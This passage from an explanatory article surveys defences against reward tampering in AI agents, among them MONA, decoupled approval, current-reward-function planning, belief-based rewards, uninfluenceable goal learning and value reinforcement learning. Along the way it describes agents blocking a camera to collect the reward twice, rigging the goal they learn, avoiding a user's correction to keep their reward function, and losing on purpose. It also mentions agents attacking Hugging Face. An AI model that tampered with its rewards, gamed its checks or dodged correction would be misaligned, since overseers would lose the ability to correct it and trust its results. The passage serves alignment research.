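The method also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, it looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, arguing that those systems' mistakes could do only limited harm. That judgement looks less secure now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

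The language-model experiments had only two steps each. To study longer sequences, the team used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and collect the reward twice. Agents did this only when they planned more than one step ahead. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to do the task well but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

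MONA and decoupled approval remove the reward for certain kinds of tampering, but neither guarantees that a model will not tamper. The model may have learned to tamper elsewhere, as in Denison's experiment.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that plans many steps ahead needs a different safeguard against altering its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for self-modifying programs, which is to score every future state with the function the agent has now:

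ordinary planning: Σ *Rₜ*(*sₜ*)

planning with the current function: Σ *R*_now(*sₜ*)

where *Rₜ* is the reward function that will be in force at time *t*. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, where a rock initially counts 1 and a diamond −1, suppose the agent can reach two rocks and one diamond. If it first changes the diamond's value to 1 and then collects everything, the altered function gives 3. The current function gives the same plan 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than the 2 for collecting only the rocks, so the agent has no reason to make the change.

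But the user wants diamonds, and the agent's response to correction depends on what it assumes about its future behaviour. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has later, it will protect the current one by walking around the user to avoid correction, and it will go on collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the current function, a later change doesn't affect its plans. It neither seeks nor avoids the user, and in this grid it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Such an agent may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and having to clear them out after a correction.

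The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or programs can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The argument also assumes that the agent can simulate the future and apply its reward function to the result. Most language models don't choose their words this way.

Protecting the reward function does not protect its input, so the agent could still stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw camera image. An agent that remembers sticking on the pictures should still believe that the goal area is empty. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they are thousands of numbers inside a neural network. The agent's observations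 must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or the agent has no basis for an accurate belief.

### Learning a goal without choosing it

Instead of protecting a fixed reward function, designers may want the agent to keep learning what people want. The agent may then influence what it learns so that it ends up with a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1.

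| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | None; the answer reveals a fact | Uninfluenceable |
| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | None on average, but it can change the answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | It decides the goal | Riggable |

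In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by 2 and asking the father didn't, because 8 is more than 1. But losing the 2 is a waste by either standard, since a banker would end up with 8 instead of 10 and a doctor with −1 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learning can generally lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss under every goal it is considering.

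A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. Even then, the agent can have an incentive to influence which reward function it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

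*Uninfluenceable* learning rules this out by requiring the goal to depend only on facts about the world:

P(*R* | history) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | history)

where *R* is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions may help it find out which world it is in, but they cannot change which goal belongs to that world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

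Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of building such a process. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's statements as evidence about it. The designers have to specify how those statements, including any the agent may have manipulated, relate to what the user wants. The agent cannot correct this specification from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

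The other approach is *counterfactual*. The agent estimates what reward function it would have received if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that function, which its actual actions cannot change. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. This approach requires accurate predictions about events that did not happen, and it can make the agent ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

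Under both approaches, the agent still has a reason to learn more about what the user wants. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

### Checking rewards against beliefs

Everitt and Hutter turn a similar idea into a rule for the agent that learns its utility function from rewards. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent may take an action only if, for every state *s* the action could lead to and every possible reward *r*,

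*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

where *B* is the agent's prediction of the reward it will receive, and *C* is the total probability of the utility functions that give *s* the value *r*. With an honest sensor, the two should agree.

Suppose a chess-playing agent assigns probability ⅔ to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and ⅓ to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. Both hypotheses value an undecided position at 0. Without the rule, the agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to always report a reward of 1. Only the mistaken hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good and value the plan at 1. The rule excludes this plan because the agent is certain it would receive a reward of 1, while its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only ⅓. Losing with a working sensor is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers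 the undecided position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, for permitted actions, the expected value reduces to

Σ P(*s* | *a*) P(*u*) *u*(*s*)

The received reward drops out of the formula, as it does for the utility agent, but this agent still learns from the reward it eventually receives. The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering.

The rule has much the same weakness as unriggable learning. If the two hypotheses about losing were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the check, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter reply that an agent with nothing to gain is unlikely to alter its sensor by accident. But their proof covers only one action followed by one reward, so it doesn't show what happens if the agent can later act on what it wrongly learned.

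The agent's beliefs about utility must also match its predictions of honest rewards. In a toy experiment with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, Everitt and Hutter achieved this match by using two states whose sensors they knew were honest. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the rule allowed the agent to choose only states with honest sensors. Whether an approximate match would be enough in a larger system is an open question.

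### What each design protects and assumes

| Design | What it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Updates, against feedback that the action taken has corrupted | Tampering changes all feedback equally; the supervisor can judge actions without seeing their results |
| MONA | Training, against tricks that one step prepares for a later one | No serious trick fits into one step; approval does not depend on outcomes |
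| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The reward function and the user's ability to correct it | The function affects the world only through the agent; its input is honest |
| Rewards calculated from beliefs | The reward function's input | The function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly; observations sometimes reveal progress |
| Direct learning of the goal | The choice of goal | The designers know how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes |
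| Counterfactual learning of the goal | The choice of goal | The agent can predict what the user would have said |
| Value reinforcement learning | Beliefs about what is valuable | Those beliefs match the agent's predictions of honest rewards; the proof covers one action and one reward |
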